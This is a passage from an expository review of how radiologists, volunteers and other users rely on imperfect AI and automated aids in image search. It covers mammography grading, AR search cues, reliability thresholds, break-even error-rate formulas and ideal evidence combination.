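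In this study, radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in 16% of cases they never did. In those cases, 61% of their grades were correct. Their accuracy was 33 percentage points lower than that when they saw a wrong suggestion and 17 points higher when they saw a right one. But the radiologists chose when to look, and most of the correct grades they gave unaided were for breasts that were clearly normal or clearly abnormal, so they may have skipped the suggestion mainly when the answer was obvious. If so, their unaided accuracy on the other cases would have been below 61%, and wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy by less than 33 points.

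Following the suggestions was reasonable on average, since they were right 73% of the time and the radiologists were right 64% of the time overall. When radiologists disagreed with a suggestion, 70% of their grades were wrong. They needed to disagree more selectively, but they had little basis for doing so because the study gave no feedback that could show which kinds of mammogram the system graded badly.

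Experience appeared to make no difference in this study, in contrast to the results of Dratsch and colleagues. However, the researchers compared the groups' average errors, in which grades that are too high cancel grades that are too low. Four of the eight wrong suggestions were too high and four were too low, so a group that followed all of them and a group that followed none could both have had an average error near zero. The comparison may therefore have hidden an effect of experience.

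### Anchoring or copying?

The radiologists' errors matched the suggestions in both direction and size. They were largest for the two breasts on which the suggestion was two grades off, one too high and one too low. Anchoring would produce this pattern. If A is the grade a reader would give alone, S is the suggested grade and w is the fraction of the distance that the reader moves, then

final grade = A + w × (S − A)

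and a suggestion that is further off pulls the answer further. But copying gives the same average. If six readers in ten adopt the suggestion outright and the other four ignore it, the average grade moves 60% of the way to S, exactly as if everyone had moved 60% of the way.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to look for individual answers between A and S. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by one grade, which leaves no grade in between. Anchoring is also a doubtful explanation here because the radiologists tended to open the suggestion in the second half of their time on a case, when many of them had probably already formed an impression. Those radiologists did not start from the suggestion, but they may have used it to choose between two neighbouring grades.

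### A pointer to the wrong object

People searching a room or a landscape cannot see everything at once, as the readers of mammograms and brain scans could on a screen, so a pointer can save them a lot of looking. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested this with 56 psychology students wearing augmented-reality headsets, which lay computer images over the wearer's view of the real world. The students had five seconds to study a picture of a small object made of coloured toy blocks, and then had to find it among 48 similar objects around a room.

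The students searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow that pointed to the object, a small map that marked its position, or a picture of it that stayed in view. For half of the students, the cues were always right. For the other half, the target was missing from the room in two of the 12 searches with each cue (17%), and the arrow or map indicated a look-alike that differed from the target in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was then to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present". The researchers had warned these students that the cues might be wrong.

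The arrow helped most, saving about 10 seconds per search. Students chose correctly 89% of the time when it was right, but only 13% rejected it when it pointed to a look-alike. The map produced nearly the same pattern. With the picture, accuracy was 80% when the target was there and 43% when it was not.

Searches with the picture are a better baseline for the wrong cues than unaided searches, where accuracy was about 65%. The target was in the room in most unaided searches, and finding an object is a different task from confirming that it is missing. The picture always showed the true target and never directed anyone to the look-alike, yet students made an error in 57% of the searches where only the look-alike was there. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the objects' similarity, and the arrow added another 30 percentage points of error.

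Poor memory, rather than trust in the arrow, may account for some of those 30 points. Students with the picture could compare it with the object in front of them, while students with the arrow had to remember what they had seen before the search. Warden and colleagues cite fading memory as one reason for mistakes. Testing a display with both the arrow and the picture would show how many errors come from poor memory and how many from deference.

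Students who accepted the object that the arrow wrongly marked took 11 seconds on average, and those who rejected it took 41. The researchers take the quick answers as a sign that students followed the arrow blindly, which is plausible, since these answers were about as fast as those given with a perfect cue. The slow answers are harder to interpret, because a student who rejects the object still has to search the rest of the room before concluding that the target is missing. Not all of the extra 30 seconds was therefore spent inspecting the marked object.

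The arrow was still the best choice overall. With one cue in six wrong, accuracy works out to about 76% with the arrow and 74% with the picture. If students had kept responding the same way, the picture would have led to higher accuracy than the arrow once more than about 23% of the cues were wrong.

The researchers had scripted these errors, and a real detector might fail in ways that are easier or harder to notice. In *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024) therefore used YOLOv5, an object-detection model, to control the arrow in a similar task. Of their 53 participants, 25 received YOLOv5's cues, which were 88.9% accurate, and 28 received perfect cues. Cues could improve accuracy and shorten searches, but people with the real detector did much worse than those with perfect cues and often followed its wrong cues.

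In *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience*, the dissertation that includes this experiment, Raikwar (2024) reports more automation bias with the live detector than in the scripted study. This happened even though a live detector's arrow can jump from one object to another as the wearer moves and the camera gets a better view. Those jumps could warn people that the system is unsure, and a scripted arrow gives no such warning. Raikwar attributes the difference in bias to the higher reliability of the detector's cues. That explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also used different headsets and participants, and one tested three kinds of cue while the other tested only the arrow.

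A second cue does not solve the problem if both come from the same model. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a dissertation at Colorado State University, combined a cue showing the target's general direction with one marking its exact position, and tested them on a wide desktop display, in an augmented-reality headset and in a moving virtual scene. The pair helped most in the headset, where the narrow field of view often left the target out of sight. But people followed wrong cues slightly more often when there were two. If the model has identified the wrong object, both cues point to it, and people may take their agreement as confirmation although it adds no evidence.

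Participants in these experiments also had to look for a less expected but more important target that had no cue, and they showed a trend towards missing it when cues were present. Researchers call this narrowing of attention *attentional tunnelling*. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* also reports it among 16 military personnel. Cues helped them find the camouflaged targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, though less so when only 75% of the cues were reliable. Even a correct cue can therefore cause people to miss something more important elsewhere in the scene.

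### Are false marks less dangerous than misses?

If readers can check a mark but not the absence of one, designers should accept more false marks in order to miss fewer targets.

Some of the evidence on experts supports this argument. Among the ten NHS readers in the 2026 eye-tracking study, sensitivity fell sharply on cancers that the software missed, while specificity rose on its false alarms. The very experienced readers of brain scans were no more suspicious of falsely marked arteries than they had been without the marks. Many of the nine radiologists in that study assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have failed to mark. People who think this way will check the marks but not the areas the software left unmarked. In the 2017 study of volunteers searching for rare cancers, the volunteers also missed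 the most cancers in images without a box, and false alarms were rare throughout.

But inspecting the marked spot helps only if the reader can recognise what is there. The inexperienced radiologists looked at harmless loops and branches and recommended 12 additional MRI scans. The students could examine the object the arrow pointed to, but they failed to reject it 87% of the time. In both studies the false target closely resembled a real one. The letter-search experiments showed that a false mark can also cause a miss elsewhere in the same image, so even a reader who correctly rejects the mark may overlook a real target.

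The argument doesn't apply to categories, because the system grades every image. A grade that is too low for a breast with cancer has the same effect as a miss, but the reader sees it as a definite suggestion. In the study of 92 radiologists, their grades were too low 73% of the time when the suggestion was too low, and too high 58% of the time when it was too high. This might mean that radiologists accept false reassurance more readily than false alarms. However, there were only four breasts of each kind, and the radiologists did not follow the suggestion for one of the four where it was too high. If they followed the other three suggestions 73% of the time, following that one 13% of the time would account for the entire difference.

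Total harm also depends on how often each error occurs. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of brain aneurysms at about 2%. If software marked 90% of aneurysms and raised a false alarm on 10% of healthy people, then among 1,000 people it would mark 18 aneurysms correctly, miss two and produce 98 false alarms. If inexperienced readers recommended an additional MRI for 40% of the false alarms, as they did in the experiment, 39 healthy people would have an unnecessary scan. At worst, the readers would also miss the two unmarked aneurysms. Very experienced readers might recommend no additional scans, and then the missed aneurysms would be the only harm.

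The radiologists in that study overwhelmingly thought that missing an aneurysm was worse than a false alarm, because the consequences can be critical. They also warned that false findings can lead to invasive tests, which can cause complications. When skilled readers can check the system's marks against clear evidence in the image, they have good reason to accept more false alarms for fewer misses. That reason is much weaker when the readers are novices, when a harmless structure closely resembles the target, or when the system suggests a grade without showing what it is based on.

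## How the model's error rate changes what people do

People tend to check a model less closely the more often it is right, so each remaining error can do more harm. Reliable aids have helped volunteers more than unreliable ones, but they have also done more harm when they were wrong. According to a rule of thumb from human-factors research, an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. The evidence for that rule is thin, and all the harmful aids in the main reanalysis came from experiments on flying aircraft or operating drones, not searching images.

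### The break-even error rate

Let e be the share of images on which the model's suggestion is wrong. On the images that the model gets right, readers gain b percentage points of accuracy over their unaided baseline for those images. On the images that it gets wrong, they lose k points against their baseline for those. Averaged over all images,

net effect = (1 − e) × b − e × k

which is zero when

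e* = b / (b + k)

Suppose that right suggestions add 12 points and wrong ones take away 30. The break-even error rate, e*, is then 12/42, or about 29%. Readers do 7.8 points better with the model than alone if it is wrong on 10% of images, and 4.8 points worse if it is wrong on 40%.

Readers' unaided accuracy must be measured separately on the images the model gets right and those it gets wrong. The invented readers from earlier score 85% and 60% on these two groups without suggestions, and 92% and 50% with them, so b is 7, k is 10 and the break-even rate is 41%. Suppose a researcher instead compares both aided figures with the readers' overall unaided accuracy, which is 82.5% if the model errs on one image in ten. The gain then appears to be 9.5 points and the loss 32.5, which gives a break-even rate of 23%. The researcher would reject a model with an error rate of 30% even though it helps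 these readers.

Real aids often help in some cases and hurt in others. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer. When people had to judge the image itself, the maps usually helped only if the model's answer was correct.

The formula also shows when blind copying pays. Suppose that a reader who answers yes or no copies the suggestion on a fraction t of the images, chosen without regard to their content, and decides alone on the rest. Then

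net effect = t × (model's accuracy − reader's unaided accuracy)

A model that is right 75% of the time raises the accuracy of people who copy its answers if they would be right 65% of the time alone, but lowers it if they would be right 85% of the time. Trusting the model more makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't turn one into the other. So no single error rate separates useful aids from harmful ones for everyone.

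Readers who check the suggestions can do better than those who copy them. If the hypothetical readers had copied blindly, their break-even model error rate would have been 20%. It was 41% because the right suggestions corrected almost half of their errors, while the wrong ones overturned only a sixth of their correct answers.

### How well the 70% rule has held up

The rule comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes their method in detail. Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies that compared people using an imperfect aid with people working unaided. The users could always see the raw information, and they knew from training or instructions that the aid made errors. Reliability meant the share of all events that the aid handled correctly, including those where it correctly gave no alert.

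The 16 studies provided 35 comparisons. Wickens and Dixon gave each one a score of 1 if the aided people did significantly better, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with scores of 2 or −2 in a few special cases. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They dropped studies without a suitable baseline, added three others and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They fitted a line to 34 comparisons from 12 studies and estimated that an aid neither helps nor harms at 65% accuracy. The confidence interval ran from 39%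 to 72%, so an aid that is wrong more often than right might still do no harm on average.

The estimated crossing point also depended on two studies by the same research group. Aided people did worse in only nine of the 34 comparisons, all from those two studies, and without them Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point. In both studies, pilots or students had several tasks to do at once, and the harm appeared on a secondary task.

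Their table of results includes several visual searches. An aid that was 67% reliable helped people in one artificial search, and an aid that was 75% reliable helped in another. Volunteers screening baggage did better with an aid that was right 78% of the time. The table combines speed and accuracy, so the benefit was not always fewer errors, but none of the search comparisons showed harm. This may be because the participants had only one task. People who are also flying an aircraft have more reason to leave the checking to the machine.

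For image search, the evidence supports the idea that better aids generally help more, but not that there is a threshold at 70%. The idea of a threshold is still somewhat useful as a warning, because people may not notice when an aid falls below it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* places the threshold at about 75% and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

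Overall reliability is a poor measure when targets are rare. In breast screening, for example, software that never marked anything would still be right about most women. Rein and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the aircraft software. Its reliability was above 65% if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below 65% if they counted none.

### Rarer errors can cost more each

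The break-even formula is easy to misuse because b and k depend on how people behave, which changes with the quality of the aid. Yeh and Wickens report in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) that when cues were less reliable, the military personnel who searched for camouflaged targets were less distracted from unexpected ones. The cues also helped them less with the expected targets, so both b and k shrank.

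*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) describes the same pattern across three decades of research on visual cues. It cites experiments by Maltz and Shinar (2003) in which people relied more on reliable cues, and so made wrong decisions when a cue was occasionally wrong. Similarly, when a task is difficult, people gain more from correct cues but miss more targets that have no cue.

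The online experiment in which people searched for a T among Ls provides enough figures to test the formula. A red circle surrounded either 75% or 25% of the targets. Here e is the share of displays containing a T that had the circle around another letter.

| | Circle on 75% of targets | Circle on 25% of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | 25% | 75% |
| Gain when the circle was right, b | 26 points | 21 points |
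| Loss when the circle was wrong, k | 21 points | 1 point |
| Net effect by the formula | +14 points | +4.5 points |
| Net effect observed | +15 points | +4 points |

With an error rate of 75%, people found 4 points more targets than they did alone, because they hardly relied on such a poor aid and its errors did almost no harm. Someone who had tested only the better aid would have calculated a break-even error rate of 26/47, or 55%, and predicted that people would find 9 points fewer targets than they would alone.

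Using results from the poorer aid to predict the harm from the better aid's errors would be more dangerous than the reverse, because the prediction would be too low. The better aid made a third as many errors, but those errors made people miss about 5 in every 100 targets, compared with less than 1 in 100 for the poorer aid. People still found more targets with the better aid because its correct circles helped so much.

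The harm from over-reliance has a limit, because readers cannot lose more cancers than they would have found alone. The ten NHS readers found 71% of the software's missed cancers when they worked unaided, and 39% when they used the software. If software missed 10% of all cancers and its readers' detection of those fell by the same 32 points, they would lose 3.2 cancers in every 100. If a better version missed only 2%, and readers trusted it so completely that they found none of those, they would lose 1.4 in every 100. Fewer women would be harmed, but a woman whose cancer the software missed would have no chance of a reader finding it, compared with 39% before.

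Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments to see how people's checking changes with an aid's quality. He separated two kinds of trust: obeying an alarm without checking it, and taking the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well. The first became more common as the aid's positive predictive value (PPV, the share of its alarms that are correct) rose, and the second as its negative predictive value (NPV, the share of its "nothing here" answers that are correct) rose. People also checked the raw information less often when the aid performed better.

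This distinction matters when targets are rare, because the two values can then differ widely. In screening, most marks are false but nearly every unmarked image is clear. If readers learn from what they see, they should grow sceptical of marks and come to trust unmarked images. The NHS readers' results fit this pattern, although the order of their reading sessions may also have contributed.

Some of this reduced checking is a deliberate choice rather than carelessness. In some of Schuler's experiments, people had to do a detection task and a tracking task at once, and they accepted less accurate detection so that they could give more attention to tracking. A radiologist with a long list of cases faces a similar choice, although missing a cancer is far more serious than losing a point in an experiment.

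Each of the studies of radiologists described so far used a single error rate, so they cannot show how the harm from an error changes with that rate. The rates were also high. The suggested grades were wrong 27% of the time for the 92 radiologists who could choose whether to look at them, and 30% of the time in the main part of the 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists. The software was wrong on 47% of the NHS readers' cases. If experts respond to reliability as volunteers do, these studies may understate the harm from an error by a product that is rarely wrong.

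### Misses and false alarms under one error rate

A single error rate also combines errors that affect people differently. Müller and colleagues criticise earlier research for this and designed their own experiments to avoid it. Their participants inspected pictures of chocolate moulds for faulty bars, always knowing whether a simulated AI had classified the mould as faulty. In half of the experiment they also saw a box around the supposed fault.

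The box helped when it was on the fault, but did harm when it was on an intact bar and the fault was elsewhere. People then spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the fault less often. The AI had still correctly classified the mould as faulty, so an accuracy measure based only on "faulty" or "not faulty" would count these harmful suggestions as correct.

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) directly compared misses with false alarms. In the study, 140 students and online volunteers looked for tanks in computer-generated grassland, helped by an aid that marked tanks with icons. For one group, the aid missed some tanks but never marked anything else, while for the other it marked every tank but also some houses. Each person worked through six levels of reliability, from 25% to 100%, and knew that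 some versions of the aid were better than others.

People performed worse as the aid became less reliable, and false marks reduced their performance more than missing ones did. Errors on distant vehicles, which were harder to make out, reduced it the most. People's ratings of their trust and workload changed much less than their performance, so they may not have realised how much the aid's errors were affecting them.

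Monfort and colleagues point out that if an aid of the first kind missed every target, the scene would look the same as it does without an aid. Each correct icon saves some work, and missing icons don't distract anyone. They cite an experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman (2011) in which people still searched better with an aid that missed up to 70% of the targets than with no aid.

With the simulated mammograms, volunteers instead missed the most cancers when there was no box. A likely reason is that each mammogram contained at most one cancer and usually none, so the absence of a box was a reasonable sign that there was nothing to find. The grassland scenes contained up to eight tanks, and people had to mark them all, so finding one marked tank did not suggest that the search was over.

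The design of the tank experiment may also have exaggerated the harm from false marks. The falsely marked houses took the place of tanks, so at 25% reliability one group had 36 tanks to find and the other only nine. People miss more targets when targets are rare, whatever the aid does, and that could explain part of the difference.

The older studies do not show whether misses or false alarms are worse. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relation between the benefit of an aid and either its hit rate or its PPV. Aids with more false alarms seemed to help less, but the trend reversed when they removed four influential comparisons. One visual search aid produced a large improvement even though only 23% of its alerts were correct.

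### Telling people how accurate the system is

If the right amount of checking depends on how often a model errs, people might do better when they know the error rate. Kunar and colleagues tested this with their simulated mammograms and about 640 online volunteers. Three versions of the system correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. For each version, the researchers told about 100 people the percentage and didn't tell another 100 or so. Everyone who saw the system's boxes knew that a box could be in the wrong place or missing.

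Volunteers missed fewer cancers as the system marked more of them. Their d′ also rose, and they became more willing to say that a cancer was present. Knowing what percentage of cancers the system marked did not change how many they missed.

With the 33% and 67% systems, people who knew the figure raised more false alarms than people who did not. The difference was small and the evidence for it weak with the 33% system (a standardised difference of 0.32), and it was somewhat larger and better supported with the 67% system (0.45). There was no difference with the 83% system. People who knew the figure also had a lower d′ across all three systems.

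Kunar and colleagues also compared each of the six groups with the 44 volunteers who had no boxes, and this comparison makes the boxes look less helpful and disclosure less harmful. Because they ran six tests on each measure, they required a p-value below 0.008. None of the six groups differed reliably from the unaided group in the number of cancers missed. Both groups with the 83% system came close, with p-values of 0.03, and both had a reliably higher d′ than the unaided group. With so few unaided volunteers, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit or harm.

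Volunteers who used the 33% system without knowing its figure raised fewer false alarms than the unaided group. Those who knew the figure did not differ from the unaided group. Results for the 67% system were similar, although the difference between volunteers who didn't know its figure and the unaided group did not pass the stricter test. Telling people the figure therefore seems to have removed an advantage of the boxes without making people do worse than they would have alone.

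The unexpected advantage may have come from the images without a box. Three-quarters of the healthy mammograms had no box, which may have reassured people who would otherwise have reported a harmless patch. People who have just learned that the system marks only a third of cancers have good reason not to be reassured by a missing box, so they will search for themselves and raise about as many false alarms as people who have no system.

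Kunar and colleagues suggest instead that knowing the figure made people trust the system too much. If so, disclosure should increase false alarms most when the figure is best, but it had no effect on them at 83%. The researchers also consider the opposite explanation, that people told of a poor hit rate may have used the system too little. They did not ask the volunteers what they thought of the system, and their analysis pools false alarms on images with and without boxes. Analyzing these images separately would help decide between the explanations, since misplaced trust should increase false alarms where there is a box, and a more independent search should increase them where there is none.

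A percentage alone is also a weak warning. Kunar and Watson (2023) tested verbal warnings in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* and found that only a strongly worded one reduced over-reliance.

### What an 83% hit rate leaves out

The percentages the volunteers received covered only the images with a cancer. Counting all the images in each version describes the three systems more fully. These figures are calculated from the experiment's design and are not findings of Kunar and colleagues.

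| Figure given to volunteers | 33% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in 200 images | 55 | 57 | 58 |
| Boxes that surrounded a cancer | 4 (7%) | 8 (14%) | 10 (17%) |
| Images without a box that contained a cancer | 4 of 145 (2.8%) | 2 of 143 (1.4%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |
| Images handled correctly | 145 (72.5%) | 149 (74.5%) | 151 (75.5%) |

The statement that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time" means that 83% of cancers get a box, but a volunteer who hears it could easily think that 83% of boxes surround a cancer. These two percentages are very different when cancers are rare.

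The results do not show that the volunteers made this mistake. If they had, those with the 83% system should have accepted more false boxes after learning the figure, but their false alarms did not rise. They also saw 48 wrong boxes in one session, which would have corrected the impression fairly quickly.

The last row of the table shows that the three systems have almost the same overall reliability, and all of them pass the 70% rule. But one marked 10 of the 12 cancers and another marked four, and the volunteers' misses differed accordingly. Overall reliability barely reflects this difference because healthy images made up 94% of the total, and the systems put boxes on the same number of them.

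Prevalence has a large effect on the PPV of marks. Let p be the share of images that contain a cancer, s the share of cancers that the system marks correctly, m the share of cancer images on which its box is in the wrong place, and f the share of healthy images on which it draws a box. With no more than one box per image,

PPV = p × s / [p × (s + m) + (1 − p) × f]

For the 83% system, s is 10/12, m is 1/12 and f is 25%. With these values, it would perform as follows in three collections of images.

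| Share of images with a cancer | Boxes that surround a cancer | Images without a box that contain a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many test sets | 71% | 10% |
| 6%, as in the experiment | 17% | 0.7% |
| 0.4%, as in screening | 1.3% | 0.04% |

In screening, only about one in 76 of the same system's boxes would surround a cancer, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 1.3%. Even if the system marked every cancer correctly, the PPV would rise only to about 1.6%. Reducing false marks would help far more. If boxes appeared on 5% of healthy images instead of 25%, the PPV would rise to about 6%.

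Test sets with many cancers therefore give readers a misleading experience of the software. In a set where half of the women have cancer, most of this system's marks are worth acting on, and one in ten unmarked images contains a cancer. In screening, nearly all of the marks would be false, and about one in 2,200 unmarked images would contain a cancer. A reader who adapts to screening will doubt marks more and search unmarked images less thoroughly, so the software's failure to mark a cancer may reduce detection more in real work than in a test set.

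A more useful description of a system would give the share of its boxes that surround a cancer and the share of images without a box that contain one. Both numbers would need recalculating for each place that uses the system. In Schuler's experiments, people who were told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to learn it for themselves.

### When a model gets worse

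People who have adapted to a model's error rate are poorly prepared for a change in it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI's advice got worse partway through a task. The researchers measured performance by how often people chose an advantageous move. Performance dropped sharply, then partly recovered. The drop is consistent with people continuing for a while to trust the model as much as its old error rate justified.

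The same work compared people's accuracy with misleading advice to their own baseline on the same cases, in two tasks that involved judging images without searching a large scene. Non-experts judging art fell from 51% correct to 34%, a loss of 17 points, and professionals judging skin conditions fell from 51% to 44%, a loss of 7 points. The difference between these losses may not be due to expertise alone, because the tasks also differed.

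The art task had five cases with misleading advice and 19 with correct advice. By the break-even formula, participants needed to gain only 4.5 points on the 19 correct-advice cases to make up for losing 17 on the five misleading ones. However, those who were most accurate when the advice was misleading tended to be less accurate when it was correct. People who resisted wrong advice often resisted correct advice too, so b and k rose and fell together across participants, as they do across aids.

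*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared a good model with a poor one in a lie-detection experiment. People reached an AUC of 0.76 with a model that scored 0.90 on its own, and 0.57 with one that scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. They followed the good model too little to match it, and with the poor one they did about as well as the model alone. The gap between the two groups shows how closely people's accuracy can follow a model's, but not whether the poor model made anyone worse than they would have been unaided. Lie detection is also very different from image search.

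Schuler's participants adapted to an aid's errors through feedback on every trial, which radiologists rarely receive. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, with 4 cancers per 1,000, would encounter about 20 cancers. If her software misses one cancer in ten, about two of them would be unmarked. If an update doubled the miss rate, about four would be unmarked, and she would learn of any she overlooked only if they were diagnosed later. With so few cases, even an attentive radiologist could not tell from her own experience that the software had become worse.

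## How much weight people give the machine, and who is misled most

People can give a model too little weight and still be misled by it. In experiments with coloured dots, simulated baggage and chest X-rays, they gained less from a good model than they could have. The radiologists who read the X-rays also moved towards the model's output on images where they should have ignored it. Readers vary widely in how much they gain or lose from using a model. More experienced readers resisted the machine more in some studies, but experience made no clear difference in others. In one reanalysis, the readers harmed by the software were the most skilled ones.

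### What an ideal reader would do

Suppose that a reader has a sensitivity index of d′h, a model has one of d′m, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the model's output shows how strong its evidence is. The reader then does best by adding the two amounts of evidence together, each weighted in proportion to the d′ of its source. The weighted sum separates target images from the others by d′h² + d′m², and its random variation has a standard deviation of √(d′h² + d′m²). Dividing the first by the second gives the d′ of the combination:

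d′ = √(d′h² + d′m²)

A reader with a d′ of 1.5 and a model with a d′ of 2.0 can reach a d′ of 2.5 together. If half of the images contain a target and the criterion is neutral, the pair is right on 89% of images, compared with 77% for the reader alone and 84% for the model alone. So adding a reader can improve on the model's accuracy even when the reader is less accurate than the model.

Much of this gain disappears when the reader and the model tend to make the same mistakes. If the random parts of their evidence had a correlation of 0.5, the best possible d′ would be 2.08, hardly better than the model's own.

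Many systems answer only yes or no, for example by showing a mark or not showing one. As with the boxed mammograms earlier, an ideal reader lowers the criterion after a "present" and raises it after an "absent", and moves it further when the model is more accurate. The table gives the results for the reader at 1.5 and the model at 2.0. It also includes a reader who moves the criterion only half as far as the ideal one.

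| Images judged correctly | Reader alone | Criterion moved half as far | Criterion moved the ideal distance | Copying the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right (84% of images) | 77% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Model is wrong (16% of images) | 77% | 58% | 36% | 0% |
| All images | 77% | 85% | 87% | 84% |

The ideal reader loses 41 points of accuracy, compared with reading unaided, on the images where the model is wrong. That loss counts as severe over-reliance when measured against the unaided baseline, even though the reader can't tell in advance which answers are wrong and any smaller shift toward the model's suggestions would lower overall accuracy. The ideal reader's 61-point gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions is about the same as that of inexperienced radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment, so a gap of that size does not by itself show that people trust a system irrationally.

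The reader who moves the criterion half as far loses about 20 points to the model's errors and still gives the model too little weight. She overrules it on 10% of the images it gets right, whereas the ideal reader would overrule it on only 3%. The same person can therefore show both over-reliance, on images where the model is wrong, and under-use, on images where it is right.

### Good aids, poorly used

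Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people with this ideal and with several cruder strategies. Across three experiments, 113 participants recruited from an Australian university judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in a square filled with both. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the difference was small. Everyone made 100 judgements alone and 100 with an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time (a d′ of 3). After every judgement, they learned whether they had been right.

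People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the aid. Copying the aid every time would have given them 93%, and ideally combining their own judgments with the aid's would have given about 96%. With the aid, their sensitivity (d′) rose by about 0.5 in each experiment but stayed about 1.0 below the ideal. In the first two experiments, they did reliably worse than if the better of the person and the aid, usually the aid, had made every decision. The difference was in the same direction in the third experiment.

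Participants moved their criterion towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have to make the best use of a yes-or-no answer. Their overall d′ was close to what they would have achieved by deferring to the aid on a random 93% of trials and deciding alone on the rest, a habit psychologists call probability matching. But they agreed with the aid far less often than that strategy would have produced, so they probably reached a similar d′ some other way.

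In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. People did no better with the number than without it, although the ideal strategy depends on it. Changing the presentation may not help much either. Bartlett and McCarley found in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* that changing the format of the aid's cues did not change how people combined the two judgements.

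A square of dots needs no searching, which limits what these results can show about finding a small target in a large image. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* made the comparison in a task closer to real work, where people judged whether a target was present in a simulated security check. It again found that people don't make the best use of an aid.

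People fall further short of the ideal as the aid gets more accurate. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people used an aid almost ideally when its accuracy was close to chance, and very inefficiently when it was reliable. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People performed better with the two good aids than with the poor one, but came closest to the ideal with the poor one. This is because the best thing to do with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, which people find easy.

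People give an aid more weight as it improves, so each remaining error hurts their performance more. But an ideal reader would increase that weight by more, so the benefit people miss also grows.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Professional radiologists also gave a model too little weight in a large experiment on chest X-rays. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first issued in 2023. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read images remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability that each of several abnormalities was present. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers scored their answers against the averaged opinion of five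 experienced chest specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they could see its output, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they came no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their error by 4%.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's output helped when it gave a very low probability of disease and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when it gave a mid-range probability and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong.

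To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how people revise a probability:

log(final odds) = b × log(LR) + d × log(own odds)

Here "own odds" are the odds the radiologist gave without the AI, and LR, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the AI's output should change those odds. For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight.

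Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, however, because a radiologist who adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the right answer. The harm came from a second mistake, which was treating the AI's output as independent evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray the radiologists had just examined.

An invented case shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose one patient in five has a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, decides it is probably harmless and puts the probability of the abnormality at 10%, while the AI puts it at 40%. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by about 2.7, because the usual rate is 20%. With the weights above, she ends up at about 16%. But if the AI's figure reflects the same shadow she has already considered, it adds little, and she should stay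 near 10%. She may even have reason to go lower, because a real abnormality would often have produced a higher figure. In the experiment, radiologists raised their probabilities when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, although the researchers calculated that an ideal reader would have lowered them.

The same radiologist can therefore rely on the AI too little when it gives strong evidence and too much when it gives none, so general advice to trust the machine more, or less, is unlikely to help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. They calculated this from the experimental data and did not test it in a clinic.

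The researchers judged correctness by specialists' opinions, since many chest conditions have no definitive test. If the AI correctly detected something the specialists missed, it would count as wrong. The main results held when the researchers used other standards, including one that left out ambiguous cases. The specialists also had the clinical history and the AI did not, so the comparison may understate the AI's accuracy.

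### Skilled readers have more to lose

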